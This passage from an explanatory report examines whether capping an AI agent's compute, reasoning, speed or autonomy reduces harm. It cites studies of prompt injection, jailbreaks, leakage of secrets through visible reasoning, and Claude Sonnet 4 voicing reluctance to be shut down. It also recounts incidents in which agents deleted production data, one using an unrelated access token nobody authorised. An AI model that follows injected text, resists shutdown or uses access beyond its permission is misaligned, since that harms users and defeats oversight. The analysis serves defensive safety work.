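The gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only twelve problems. The gains on the two software benchmarks were small partly because testers already allow millions of tokens on them, so the comparison starts from a high budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a follow-up to the March tests, reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on these two benchmarks by about 25%, so capping a coding agent at 1 million tokens would noticeably reduce its performance.

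There is some evidence that extra tokens stop helping on software tasks sooner than on cyber tasks. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on software tasks, it allowed 32 million tokens per attempt but saw only a modest effect beyond 5 million. However, the limits of adding tokens are still unclear to METR, according to *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, a blog post by a METR staff member writing as joelbkr.

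AISI suspects that extra computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running its code. The results on Humanity's Last Exam are consistent with this. The larger budget added 15.5 points when the software gave the model feedback on whether each answer was right, and 8.3 points when it didn't.

A cap also affects long tasks before short ones. For 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent had needed with the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task took thousands of tokens and an hour-long task took millions. AISI estimates that a week's work would take billions. Individual tasks vary a lot around this trend, but it means that an inference budget mainly limits the length of the tasks an agent can complete.

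Some harm takes very little computation. An agent can destroy a company's data with a delete command only a few tokens long, and a cap tight enough to prevent that would also prevent nearly everything else the agent could do.

### Many short attempts

Suppose a deployer caps each attempt at 2 million tokens but lets people start as many attempts as they like. In AISI's example, each attempt succeeds 5% of the time and fails 95% of the time. The chance that at least one of 25 attempts succeeds is:

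1 − 0.95²⁵ = 1 − 0.277 ≈ 72%

The 25 attempts use 50 million tokens in total, the same as one long run with a 30% chance of success. Capping each attempt more than doubles the chance of success for the same computation.

This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that each has a 5% chance of success, whatever the task. Tasks usually differ in difficulty. If the model always solves one task in twenty and never solves the others, its average is also 5%, but 25 attempts will solve only 5% of the tasks. If half the tasks have a 10% chance and the rest are impossible, 25 attempts will solve about 46% of all the tasks. So 72% is the most that 25 independent attempts could achieve with this average.

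McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten runs that each had a tenth of the budget, and counted a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. The ten short runs did better on average on all five benchmarks, so cutting the budget per attempt by 90% did not reduce average success when the agent had ten attempts. On Humanity's Last Exam, success rose from 42% with one long run to 61% with ten short ones. On FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and TerminalBench, it rose by only three to six percentage points, far less than it would have if the attempts had been independent and the tasks equally hard.

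Capping each attempt does remove some capability when the cap is very tight. On SWE-Bench Pro, ten short runs outperformed one long run only when each short run had at least 2.3 million tokens. Some newer models, namely GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also solved more FrontierMath problems in one long run than when the researchers split the budget across shorter runs.

Someone also has to recognise the successful attempt. This is easy for AISI's cyber tasks, where the agent must recover a hidden piece of text, and for research tasks where the agent can see its score as it works. joelbkr notes that a single run on such research tasks tends to level off, but a simple program can start many shorter runs and keep the best result. Recognising success is harder when nothing checks the answers. METR cites earlier research in which the usual ways of choosing among a model's answers stopped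 giving better results after several hundred samples.

A badly chosen cap on each attempt could save an attacker money. Irregular recommends measuring the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. In its tests and AISI's, this cost was high at small budgets because almost nothing succeeded. It fell as the budget grew, then rose again as agents spent tokens on runs that had already gone wrong. A cap near the budget where this cost is lowest would end those runs early and leave more money for new attempts. To limit what repeated attempts can achieve, a deployer also has to cap the total computation across attempts and recognise which attempts are part of the same effort.

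### The same cap on a newer model

AISI also uses a fixed cap to compare models over time. It allows each model 2.5 million tokens per task and estimates its time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes under that cap. In February 2026, AISI had estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, the horizon under an unchanged cap would grow almost sixfold in a year (2 to the power 12/4.7 is 5.9).

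Two models have since exceeded that trend. AISI's collection contains six tasks estimated to take an expert more than eight hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, solved all six on every attempt under a cap of 2.5 million tokens, so the cap did not reduce its performance on them. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt under the cap, and did the same on the sixth when the cap was removed. Six tasks are a small sample, and AISI has timed few people on them, so some may be easier than the estimates suggest.

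The cap still affects results across the whole collection of tasks. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on AISI's expert-level tasks with 50 million tokens. In the July follow-up, AISI estimates that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthens the best models' horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. These estimates seem inconsistent with perfect scores on tasks of more than eight hours, probably because AISI fits the horizon to results on tasks of every length, and models sometimes fail tasks that people finish quickly.

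Those figures give a rough estimate of how long a cap's effect lasts. Cutting the token budget to a twentieth cuts the horizon to a seventh. Making up that loss takes 2.8 doublings of the horizon, or about 13 months at 4.7 months per doubling. So a model released about a year from now could do under the cap what today's best model does with 20 times the tokens. If models keep improving faster than the trend, the cap's effect will end sooner.

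Newer models do more within a cap partly because they waste fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models needed fewer tokens to solve a task on four of six benchmarks, including the cyber tasks. The models improved more in how hard a task they could solve and how consistently they succeeded. A cap set in dollars also weakens as token prices fall.

A fixed cap on computation can remove more capability from each new model while still leaving it more capable of harm than the one before. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the horizon rose about 60% more steeply with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million.

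### The useful work that a cap removes

None of these curves separates harmful work from useful work. A security team looking for weaknesses in its own systems needs the same abilities as an intruder. In AISI's example, a cut from 50 million tokens to 2 million would reduce performance by 25 points per attempt for either of them. In mathematics, a cut from 10 million tokens to 1 million would reduce performance by about 12 points, with no obvious gain in safety.

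A cap removes much less useful capability when the intended work takes few tokens and the feared misuse takes many. On HealthBench, all six models' scores levelled off within 16,000 tokens, although McFadyen and colleagues warn that their automatic grading may have hidden further gains. A company that offers only health advice could set its cap there and probably lose very little. AISI estimates that an hour-long cyber task takes millions of tokens, more than 60 times that cap. A company that offers a coding agent can't use a cap to block long cyber attacks without also blocking long programming jobs, because both take millions of tokens.

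## Does less reasoning make a model behave more safely?

A cap on computation limits what a model can do. It may also change how the model behaves, such as whether it refuses a harmful request or obeys instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page. Reducing a model's ability does not necessarily make its behaviour safer, because a model on a small computation budget may be more likely to attempt a long cyber attack even if it is too weak to finish it.

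When researchers varied how much models reasoned, more reasoning made the models safer in several tests, changed little in others, and sometimes made them less safe. The effect depended largely on the kind of misbehaviour they tested for.

### Tests in which more reasoning helped

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI attacked two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, while varying how long the models reasoned. In most tasks it was clear whether the attack had worked. In one, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked stretch of text in which the attacker tried to make it answer 42. In another, it had to answer a question from a web page that contained planted instructions. This kind of attack, called prompt injection, matters for agents because they read so much material written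 by strangers.

As the models reasoned for longer, the attacks succeeded less often, in many cases almost never. The researchers hadn't trained the models against these attacks, so the improvement came from the extra reasoning.

Forty people also attacked o1-preview without knowing which of five reasoning levels it was using. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, with little difference among the three levels in between. Each average covers only 20 successful prompts. The researchers then tried the successful prompts at the other levels. These prompts worked 36% of the time at the lowest level and 19% at the highest. This second comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of reasoning, because every prompt retried at the lowest level had already worked at a higher one.

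However, more reasoning gave little protection against requests for information that is harmful in some contexts and legitimate in others, because the attacker, another AI model, could usually phrase the request so that it broke no rule. Zaremba and colleagues argue that reasoning helps a model apply a rule to an unfamiliar case but doesn't determine what the rule should be.

A very small reasoning budget also protected the model in a few tests, because the model couldn't do what the attacker wanted. For example, a model can't give the right answer multiplied by seven unless it can find the right answer. Attacks in these tests succeeded more often as reasoning increased from a very low level, then less often as it increased further. A moderate cap could therefore be worse than either a very tight cap or no cap.

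Balaji and colleagues at Argonne National Laboratory found that reasoning also helped much smaller models. They trained L1 further to make it safer, and tested versions with 1.5 and 8 billion weights on 60 harmful questions worded to get past a refusal. The share of safe answers rose with the requested reasoning length.

They also tried saving computation by storing each weight less precisely. At 512 tokens, the shortest length they tested, going from 16 bits per weight to 4 cut the number of safe answers from 24 to 6 out of 60 (40% to 10%), which is unlikely to be chance. Going to 8 bits cut it by two to four answers (3 to 7 percentage points), which could well be chance.

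The benefit was clearest when the harmful aim was hard to see. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, broke harmful requests into incomplete pieces, scattered them through long passages from books, and ended with a neutral question, so a model could discover the aim only by putting the pieces together. When the whole request appeared in one place, the 15 models they tested gave safe responses at least 95% of the time on average. When it was in pieces, this fell to 55% with no surrounding text and 42% with 64,000 tokens of book text.

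The researchers then varied the effort setting on GPT-oss, a pair of models whose weights OpenAI has published. The table shows the share of safe responses when the request was split into pieces.

| Model | Length of text | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-120b | Pieces only | 72% | 91% | 92% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 64,000 tokens | 12% | 40% | 63% |
| GPT-oss-20b | 16,000 tokens | 7% | 60% | 76% |

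Fu and colleagues counted a response as unsafe only if it fully carried out the harmful aim. At low effort, the larger model did this 88% of the time in the longest texts. Its main failure was not refusing, since it could still find the pieces, combine them and act on the result. The low setting had therefore left its ability to do harm largely intact.

Judging by its written reasoning, the smaller model may have improved because it recognised harmful aims more often. At low effort, 73% of its responses carried out the aim without recognising it as harmful, compared with 13% at high effort. The share in which it gave a warning but still complied fell less, from 20% to 10%. Fu and colleagues caution that the written reasoning doesn't prove that better recognition caused the improvement. A model can also score higher on a test like this by refusing more requests overall, including harmless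 ones.

Young (2025), in *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale*, also reports that automated attacks spread over several turns of conversation succeeded 97% of the time against Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and 42% of the time against Kimi K2 Thinking. Young attributes the gap to turning reasoning on, but lists the two as separate models, so differences in their training may explain part of it.

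### Tests in which it made little difference

Wu and colleagues tested 12 open models of 7 to 32 billion weights and found that more reasoning helped them resist some attacks but hardly changed how they handled openly harmful requests. When QwQ-32B's reasoning budget rose from 100 to 16,000 tokens, the rate at which it ignored planted instructions rose from about 35% to 75%, and the rate at which it kept a secret in its instructions from an attacker rose from about 60% to 80%. Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of openly harmful requests at every budget.

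One possible explanation is that whether a model will refuse is largely determined before it starts to reason. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) tested this on four open models with thousands of harmful and harmless prompts. To choose each token, a model computes a long list of numbers, its internal state. The researchers trained a probe, a simple statistical classifier, to predict from the state at the first reasoning token whether the model would eventually refuse.

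A probe's AUROC is the probability that it gives a higher score to a random prompt that the model went on to refuse than to a random prompt that it went on to answer. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect probe gets 1. The probes got between 0.84 and 0.95. Probes that had only the text of the first token did little better than guessing.

Some prompts are so obviously harmful or harmless that any amount of reasoning would lead to the same answer, so a predictable outcome doesn't prove that the reasoning was useless. Ri and colleagues therefore also cut the reasoning off at a fifth of its normal length and had the model answer eight times from that point. The eight answers nearly always agreed on whether to refuse. In 15 to 34% of complete reasoning records, the text switched between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance, but most switches had no measurable effect on the answer.

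A final experiment compared 32 answers to each prompt with reasoning on and 32 with it off. The majority outcome stayed the same for 70 to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the set of prompts. Where it changed, reasoning mostly made three of the models more willing to answer both harmful and harmless prompts, while it made the fourth, GPT-oss-20b, more likely to refuse both. No model got better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. Turning reasoning off would change the majority outcome for up to 30% of prompts, which is not trivial, but it would mainly replace harmful answers with needless refusals, or the reverse in GPT-oss-20b.

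*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) examined a different behaviour, in which a model puts protecting a particular subject ahead of the consequences. Eight models gave four answers to each of 285 prompts, with only the effort setting changed. Several models showed less of this behaviour at higher effort, but the pattern was not consistent across all eight. Inserting reasoning that favoured protection made models more likely to choose it, so the content of the reasoning had a clearer effect than the amount.

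### Tests in which more reasoning did harm

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions about being switched off. As Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned for longer, the share of its answers that accepted shutdown fell from 60% to 47%. The share rose slightly for OpenAI's o3, from 72% to 76%, and stayed at 71 to 72% for DeepSeek R1. Without reasoning, Sonnet 4 tended to deny any wish to continue, but when allowed 16,384 tokens of reasoning it often described a reluctance to stop, though it also questioned whether this was real or simulated.

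These answers are weak evidence of danger because the model was filling in a questionnaire and had no means of resisting a shutdown. Gema and colleagues ran 15 safety tests and focused on this one because its pattern was clear, while most of the others were flat or noisy. They also varied the amount of reasoning partly through the prompt, with phrases from "don't think" to "ultrathink", so the wording changed along with the amount of reasoning. Even if the effect is real, less reasoning may only have made Sonnet 4 less likely to express an inclination it had either way.

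The same study found that longer reasoning can make a model easier to distract. Claude Opus 4 had to count two objects in a prompt padded with irrelevant mathematics. It was right almost every time with little or no reasoning, but only 85 to 90% of the time with long reasoning.

Wu and colleagues found a more general problem when outsiders can read the reasoning. A model that is told to keep a password secret may write the password down while working out how to respond. If the reasoning is visible, the secret is out, whatever the final answer says. Suppose each token has a probability of at least *p* of revealing something it shouldn't. Over *L* tokens:

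chance of at least one leak ≥ 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴸ

If the chance *p* of a leak at each token is one in 10,000, the chance of at least one leak is about 1% over 100 tokens and 80% over 16,000. In practice *p* varies from token to token, but a longer record contains everything in the shorter one, so continuing cannot undo a leak.

When the model R1-Qwen-14B reasoned for 100 tokens, about 90% of its reasoning was free of the behaviour requested in a planted instruction. At 16,000 tokens, less than 20% was. Wu and colleagues point out that this matters little if the attacker only wants to change the final answer. But an attacker who wants a secret or dangerous instructions can take them straight from the reasoning, which makes the drop matter a great deal.

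Hiding the reasoning removes much of this risk, but not all of it. In a public competition, attackers extracted hidden reasoning from o1-preview and o1-mini. Some models can also call tools while they reason, so an unsafe step can have an effect before there is an answer to check. Wu and colleagues simulated this by telling models that they could make such calls. Phi-4-reasoning avoided unsafe calls in 100% of cases with a reasoning budget of 100 tokens, but in about 87% with a budget of 8,000. The tools weren't real, so this is only preliminary evidence about working agents.

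Training a model to reason can also weaken its refusals. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) describes two models, with 3 and 7 billion weights, that became less safe after such training. The harm came mainly from responses that used extended reasoning. In 67% of those harmful responses, the reasoning mentioned safety or ethics, so failure to notice the problem was not the main cause.

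The researchers then added a penalty during training to protect the models' safety, and it worked differently in each. The smaller model began to use extended reasoning in every response, up from 46%, but the share of those responses that were harmful fell from 42% to 10%. The larger model became safer mainly by reasoning less often. It used extended reasoning in 18% of responses, down from 60%, and about two-fifths of those were still harmful. Multiplying these figures shows that harmful responses with extended reasoning fell from 19% to 10% of all responses in the smaller model and from 23% to 8% in the larger.

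### What could reconcile the results

The kind of threat probably explains much of the disagreement. Ri and colleagues and Fu and colleagues both tested GPT-oss-20b. Turning reasoning on changed the outcome for at most 30% of Ri's prompts, whereas raising the reasoning effort from low to high increased the share of safe responses in Fu's tests from 7% to 76%. The comparisons differ, since one turns reasoning on and the other increases it. But both results make sense if reasoning helps most when a model has to work out what it is being asked to do. When a request states its aim openly, the model has most of the information it needs before it starts reasoning.

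Extra reasoning also seems to help more when the model has a clear rule to apply. In Wu's injection tests, the prompt told the model not to follow instructions in the data, and a longer reasoning budget gave it more room to apply that rule. Harmful requests are often more ambiguous. Extra reasoning is also less useful if the model recognises the problem and complies anyway, as the models trained to reason often did.

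The benefit of extra reasoning also varies between models. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, propose that reasoning protects a model only if training has prepared it to interpret the kind of input an attacker has altered. They tested models that read both images and text, using images with small changes designed to mislead the models. Extra reasoning gave one ordinary model little protection, but it helped considerably after the researchers trained the model's image-reading component to cope with such changes.

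In one example, the picture showed a weevil, a beetle with a long snout. The snout came up 28 times in the retrained model's reasoning and four times in the original model's. The original model concluded that the snout was absent and gave the wrong answer. McDonald and colleagues worked mainly with altered images, so their explanation may not fully apply to text, but it would account for why some models gain much more from reasoning than others.

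Studies also differ in what the attacker can see and use. Young suggests that studies finding that more reasoning makes models less safe often use attacks aimed at the reasoning itself, while those finding a benefit use more general attacks. Wu's results fit this, because the same models could become safer in their final answers but less safe in their visible reasoning as the reasoning budget grew.

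The length of the input affects how much reasoning a model needs to behave safely. When Fu's test contained only the pieces of the request, going from medium to high effort raised GPT-oss-120b's share of safe responses by one percentage point. With 64,000 tokens of text, the same change raised it by 23 points. A reasoning budget that is large enough for a short question may therefore be too small for an agent to behave safely when reading a long document, even if the agent can still finish its task.

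### How far the overcooled reactor is a fair comparison

At low effort, GPT-oss does less of the reasoning that would expose a harmful aim, but it still receives the whole request and can still carry it out. An overcooled reactor has a similar problem, because it keeps receiving feed that it is too cold to use up. The low setting can look reassuring in both cases, because the reactor is well below its temperature limit and the model is using few tokens.

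Wu's models refused openly harmful requests about as often with 100 tokens of reasoning as with 16,000. Limiting reasoning is dangerous when a request's harmful aim takes time to uncover. Similarly, a fast chemical reaction can keep up with the feed even in a cold vessel, but a slow one is dangerous because it can't.

The comparison fails once the limit is raised. Warming the reactor can release the energy of the accumulated feed all at once. A model that overlooks a harmful aim does the harm in that response, so raising its reasoning budget afterwards releases no backlog. An agent may carry a planted instruction forward in its record, but more reasoning would usually improve its chance of detecting the instruction, whereas more heat makes the reactor's problem worse.

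The effects of cooling are also easier to predict than those of cutting a model's reasoning. In the dye process, each drop in temperature left more feed unreacted, whereas a single cut in reasoning can increase one risk and reduce another. Cutting reasoning from 16,000 tokens to 100 made the answers from Wu's models more likely to follow planted instructions, but it also made their visible reasoning less likely to reveal secrets.

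A deployer therefore can't assume that a model will pass safety tests at low effort because it passed them at high effort, or the reverse. Gema and colleagues recommend testing across the full range of reasoning lengths. Fu's results suggest that these tests should also include documents as long as those the system will read.

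## Does slowing an agent's actions give people time to stop it?

An agent that misjudges a request does less damage if someone stops it early, and slowing it down gives people more time to do that. The extra time helps when harm builds up over many actions and someone is watching, but not when a single action does all the damage.

### Process safety time

Chemical engineers call the time available to prevent an accident the process safety time. *Process Safety Time*, from the engineering industry body EEMUA, defines it as the period between a failure and the hazardous event that follows if no safety function acts. At Bhopal, it ran from when the water entered to when the gas was released, and colder methyl isocyanate would have lengthened it.

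Only part of this time is available for a response. *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), from the refining magazine PTQ, divides the time at the trip point, the reading at which an automatic device acts. If a vessel would burst ten minutes after a fault, and its pressure reaches the trip point after eight, the device has two minutes to prevent the burst.

An agent's action rate sets its equivalent of process safety time, the time between a fault and the harm it causes if nobody intervenes. Suppose an agent goes wrong and does its damage 60 actions later. People have 30 seconds to stop it if it takes two actions a second, and an hour if it takes one action a minute.

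Other harm builds up with every action, as when an agent deletes files one by one. In that case:

harmful actions = number of agents × action rate × time to detect and respond

If someone stops an agent after five minutes, at two actions a second it will have taken 600 actions, but at one a minute it will have taken only five. However, limiting each agent's speed does not limit the total number of actions taken by a group of agents. At one action a minute each, 700 agents would take 3,500 actions in the same five minutes. METR found that about 700 agents joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

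If a deployer could tolerate ten harmful actions in those five minutes, each of the 700 agents would have to wait almost six hours between actions. A shared limit of two actions a minute would have the same effect for any number of agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends platform-wide limits of this kind on how many sub-agents run at once and how often they call APIs.

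The formula treats the time to detect and respond as fixed, but slowing an agent can also delay detection. Suppose an alarm sounds after *k* harmful actions, and people then need some time to respond. For one agent:

harmful actions = *k* + action rate × response time

If an alarm goes off after ten harmful actions and people take five minutes to stop the agent, it can take 610 harmful actions in total at two a second, or 15 at one a minute. Slowing the agent doesn't prevent the first ten. If the alarm counts each agent's actions separately, 700 agents could take nine harmful actions each, or 6,300 in all, without setting it off.

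### Ways to slow or stop an agent

A rate limit caps the number of actions an agent can take in a period, and the length of the period matters. A limit of 60 actions an hour averages one a minute, but an agent taking two actions a second could use its whole hourly allowance in 30 seconds.

A fixed delay holds each action for a set time before carrying it out. If the agent waits for each result before it acts again, a 30-second delay also limits it to two actions a minute. If it sends actions without waiting, they take effect at the same rate as before, only later. The delay still helps, because people can cancel the actions that are on hold:

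harmful actions = number of agents × action rate × (time to detect and respond − delay)

If the delay before each action takes effect is at least as long as the time needed to detect a problem and respond, no actions take effect before the agent is stopped. For an agent that issues two actions a second and is stopped after five minutes, a 30-second delay reduces the number that take effect from 600 to 540, and a five-minute delay reduces it to zero.

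A waiting period applies only to actions that people could not otherwise undo. When an agent deletes a database, for example, the system hides the data but keeps it until the period ends. Other work continues at full speed.

A trip halts everything when some measurement crosses a limit. It can respond much faster than a person could, but it doesn't slow the agent beforehand. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes trips in stages, which it calls circuit breakers. A sudden rise in transactions between agents might first trigger rate limits for the fastest agents and, in serious cases, a pause of all non-essential activity. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also recommends staged controls, from slowing an agent to shutting it down, that operate outside the agent's own reasoning.

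Deployers need to test that an agent's stop controls work. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, found that the pause, cancel and timeout functions in six widely used agent frameworks did not reliably prevent further actions from taking effect. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) concludes that operators should not rely on the agent's cooperation, so asking it to stop is no substitute for working controls.

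### Evidence from automated trading

On 1 August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital lost control of a program that sent its customers' orders to the stock market. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, traces the fault to a software update that a technician had failed to copy to one of eight servers. Orders meant for the new software activated old code on that server. The old code should have stopped once it had filled an order, but Knight had moved the function that counted the shares and had not retested the code.

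In 45 minutes, Knight's program turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, or about 1,500 a second. Knight eventually lost over $460 million, about $10 million for each of those minutes. It agreed to the settlement without admitting or denying the findings.

More time would not necessarily have saved Knight, because its staff had missed a warning. From 8:01 a.m., almost an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails that identified the error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account, but their monitoring software gave no automatic alerts, didn't show the account's limit, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Staff also tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers where it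 was working, which activated the old code there too.

An automatic cutoff could have acted much sooner. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account but had not connected it to a system that could block orders. The unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion, an average of roughly $2.5 million per second over 45 minutes. If they had built up evenly in that account, a cutoff at $2 million would have acted within a second. It might also have interrupted legitimate trading, since the account held positions from other sources.

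Some exchanges delay orders to stop the fastest traders from profiting at the expense of slower ones, not to give people time to intervene. Khapko and Zoican (2019), in *Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?*, list six exchanges with such delays, none longer than nine milliseconds. They also tested longer delays on 56 students in a simulated market. Groups of three raced for a profitable trade, which a computer could cancel before any of them reached it. Before each race, the students could spend part of an allowance on faster trading.

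Without a delay, the students spent 75% of the allowance on speed. A delay that also applied to the computer did not change that share, probably because everyone kept the same place in the race. When the computer could cancel without delay, spending on speed fell by about a fifth.

Results from real exchanges are mixed. Khapko and Zoican cite one study that found shares became harder to trade after a Toronto exchange introduced a delay of one to three milliseconds in 2015, and another that found no effect on the wider market. The exchange changed its fees at the same time, so the delay's effect is hard to isolate.

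These studies do not test whether delays prevent accidents. But the experiment illustrates why a delay on an agent's actions should not apply to the command that cancels them. If both wait five minutes, every action the agent sent before the cancel command will still take effect. One of the six exchanges, run by Thomson Reuters, exempted cancellations from its delay.

### A database deleted in nine seconds

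In spring 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, an American company that makes booking software for car-rental firms. According to Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*, which relies on PocketOS founder Jer Crane's account, the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a problem with its login details. It used an access token from an unrelated file to delete a storage volume at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. The deletion took nine seconds, and Railway's system did not require confirmation.

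Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* reports that Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. That is quick for a person, but the deletion took only about nine seconds. More than 30 hours later, Crane wrote that Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. Railway eventually recovered it, according to Abdelwahab's post on the company's blog, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

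A waiting period would have helped, but limiting the agent's action rate would not, because a single command did the damage. Railway already kept a volume for 48 hours after a customer deleted it through the dashboard, but deleted it immediately when the command came through the API, which the agent used. Railway (2026) announced on 1 May that the API would also wait 48 hours, far longer than the 10 minutes Crane took to raise the alarm. Abdelwahab summarises the approach as making destructive actions slow and recoverable ones fast.

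A waiting period doesn't help when an action has to take effect immediately. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) cautions that emergency stops and rollbacks may not work when an agent's actions are irreversible.

### Rate limits already in use

A rate limit is more useful against repeated deletions. In the talk *Give the Agent a Budget, Not a Token*, Anthropic engineer Malhotra (2026) describes a cleanup agent that deleted about 200 computing jobs in 90 seconds. A filter had come out empty, so the agent selected every job instead of the few it was meant to remove. The deletions affected about 20 engineers, and some of the jobs may have been long training runs with no saved progress.

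A neighbouring team then limited the number of deletions per hour for each type of resource in each namespace, a separate section of the computing system. Malhotra says a rate limit would have stopped the agent after a few tens of deletions, but that depends on what the limit counts. If the 200 jobs had been spread evenly across 20 namespaces, a limit of ten per namespace would have allowed all the deletions. A limit on commands could also fail, because one command can delete many jobs.

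Agents also shouldn't be able to choose the name attached to their requests, because an agent that has used up its allowance could then get another by changing its name. In the system Malhotra describes, separate software attaches the name, and the agent cannot edit it. People can override the deletion limit in exceptional cases, but not from inside an agent's session.

GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls* documents similar limits for agents that work on software projects. The agents can only read. When an agent requests a change, a separate system checks and records the request and limits how often such changes happen. Users can also limit how long a run lasts and set a date after which the agent will no longer start.

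No controlled test of rate limits or delays on AI agents appears to have been published. Malhotra's estimate is an engineer's judgement about one incident. A proper test would run the same agents with and without a limit while people monitored them, and count the harmful actions each agent took before someone stopped it.

### When extra time does not help

Slowing an agent achieves little if nobody is watching it. If nobody checks an agent for ten hours, one harmful action a minute adds up to 600, as many as an agent taking two a second would complete in the five minutes before someone stopped it.

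Asking people to check more actions may not solve this. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) found that reviewers agreed only moderately about which of 125 agent actions were risky. Turan also modelled a reviewer who tires as requests increase. In the model, sending more actions for review made the system safer up to a point, then less safe. Turan assumed the fatigue rather than measuring it, but Knight's unread emails show that people can easily overlook frequent messages.

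Alerts based on totals are less demanding for the people who receive them. Malhotra's team used one agent to investigate failed jobs and set an alert on how many investigations it opened per hour. One morning the alert paged an engineer. Each investigation looked reasonable on its own, but dozens of the failures had the same cause.

People also need some sign that something is wrong. Malhotra notes that if an agent mistakenly switches a software test back on, the errors are visible and easy to correct. But if it mistakenly switches a test off, every remaining check may pass while a bug gets through. Similarly, a 48-hour waiting period can save a live database, because people notice at once when it disappears, but it probably won't save an archive that nobody opens for a month.

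Slowing every action also makes useful work much slower. A task of 500 actions takes about four minutes at two actions a second but more than eight hours at one a minute. If only five of the actions are deletions, limiting deletions alone to one a minute adds about five minutes.

Slowing an agent can increase the harm when its job is to stop a fast attack. Suppose a defending agent needs five actions to shut out an attacker who takes two actions a second. If the defender works at the same speed, it needs 2.5 seconds, and the attacker takes five actions in that time. If the defender is limited to one action a minute, it needs five minutes, and the attacker, who doesn't have to follow the limit, takes 600 actions.

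A deployer could exempt protective actions that people can easily undo, such as locking an account, from the speed limit and keep it for irreversible ones. But the agent could then make mistakes quickly too. At two actions a second, it could lock 1,000 accounts in just over eight minutes if it mistook ordinary activity for an attack.

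## What does lowering an agent's autonomy change?

Lowering an agent's autonomy makes some of its actions depend on a person's decision, without changing the model, its tools or its abilities. This differs from slowing the agent, which gives people more time to step in. The benefit of lowering autonomy depends on how good people's decisions are. In a test with more than a thousand people, participants approved about six out of every seven clearly dangerous commands.

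### Five levels and one invoice

Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, trace the practice of grading automation to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank published in 1978 for remotely controlling undersea equipment. At the bottom, a person does everything. Halfway up, the computer acts once a person approves, and one level higher, it acts unless the person stops it in time. At the top, it decides and acts alone. SAE, an engineering standards body, later graded cars from 0 to 5 by how much of the driving they do and whether someone must be ready to take over.

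*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades an agent's autonomy by the role its user plays. Suppose a company uses an agent to help pay a forged supplier invoice for £8,000 that gives a fraudster's bank account. The agent has the same model and tools at every level.

1. Operator: an employee does the work and calls on the agent for help, such as finding the matching order. The employee types in the bank details and may notice that they are new.
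2. Collaborator: the employee and the agent plan the work together and divide it between them. The agent might check the amounts while the employee makes the payment. The employee can see what the agent is doing and take over any part of it.
3. Consultant: the agent leads and asks for the employee's knowledge or preferences, for example whether the supplier has changed banks. The employee can pause it and ask for changes, but may have no way to take over directly.
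4. Approver: the agent does everything, and contacts the employee only when it is stuck or needs approval for a consequential action. The employee sees a request to pay £8,000, which may not mention that the account is new.
5. Observer: the agent pays. The employee can read the log and press an emergency off-switch, but the money has gone by the time the payment appears in the log.

The forgery is equally likely to fool the agent at every level of autonomy. As the agent's autonomy rises, the employee sees less of the evidence before the money is sent.

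### Capability and permission

Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's autonomy is distinct from its ability, so developers can deliberately choose how much autonomy to give it. Even a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. They suggest that an outside body could certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. Developers would have to renew the certificate whenever they changed the agent's tools or surroundings.

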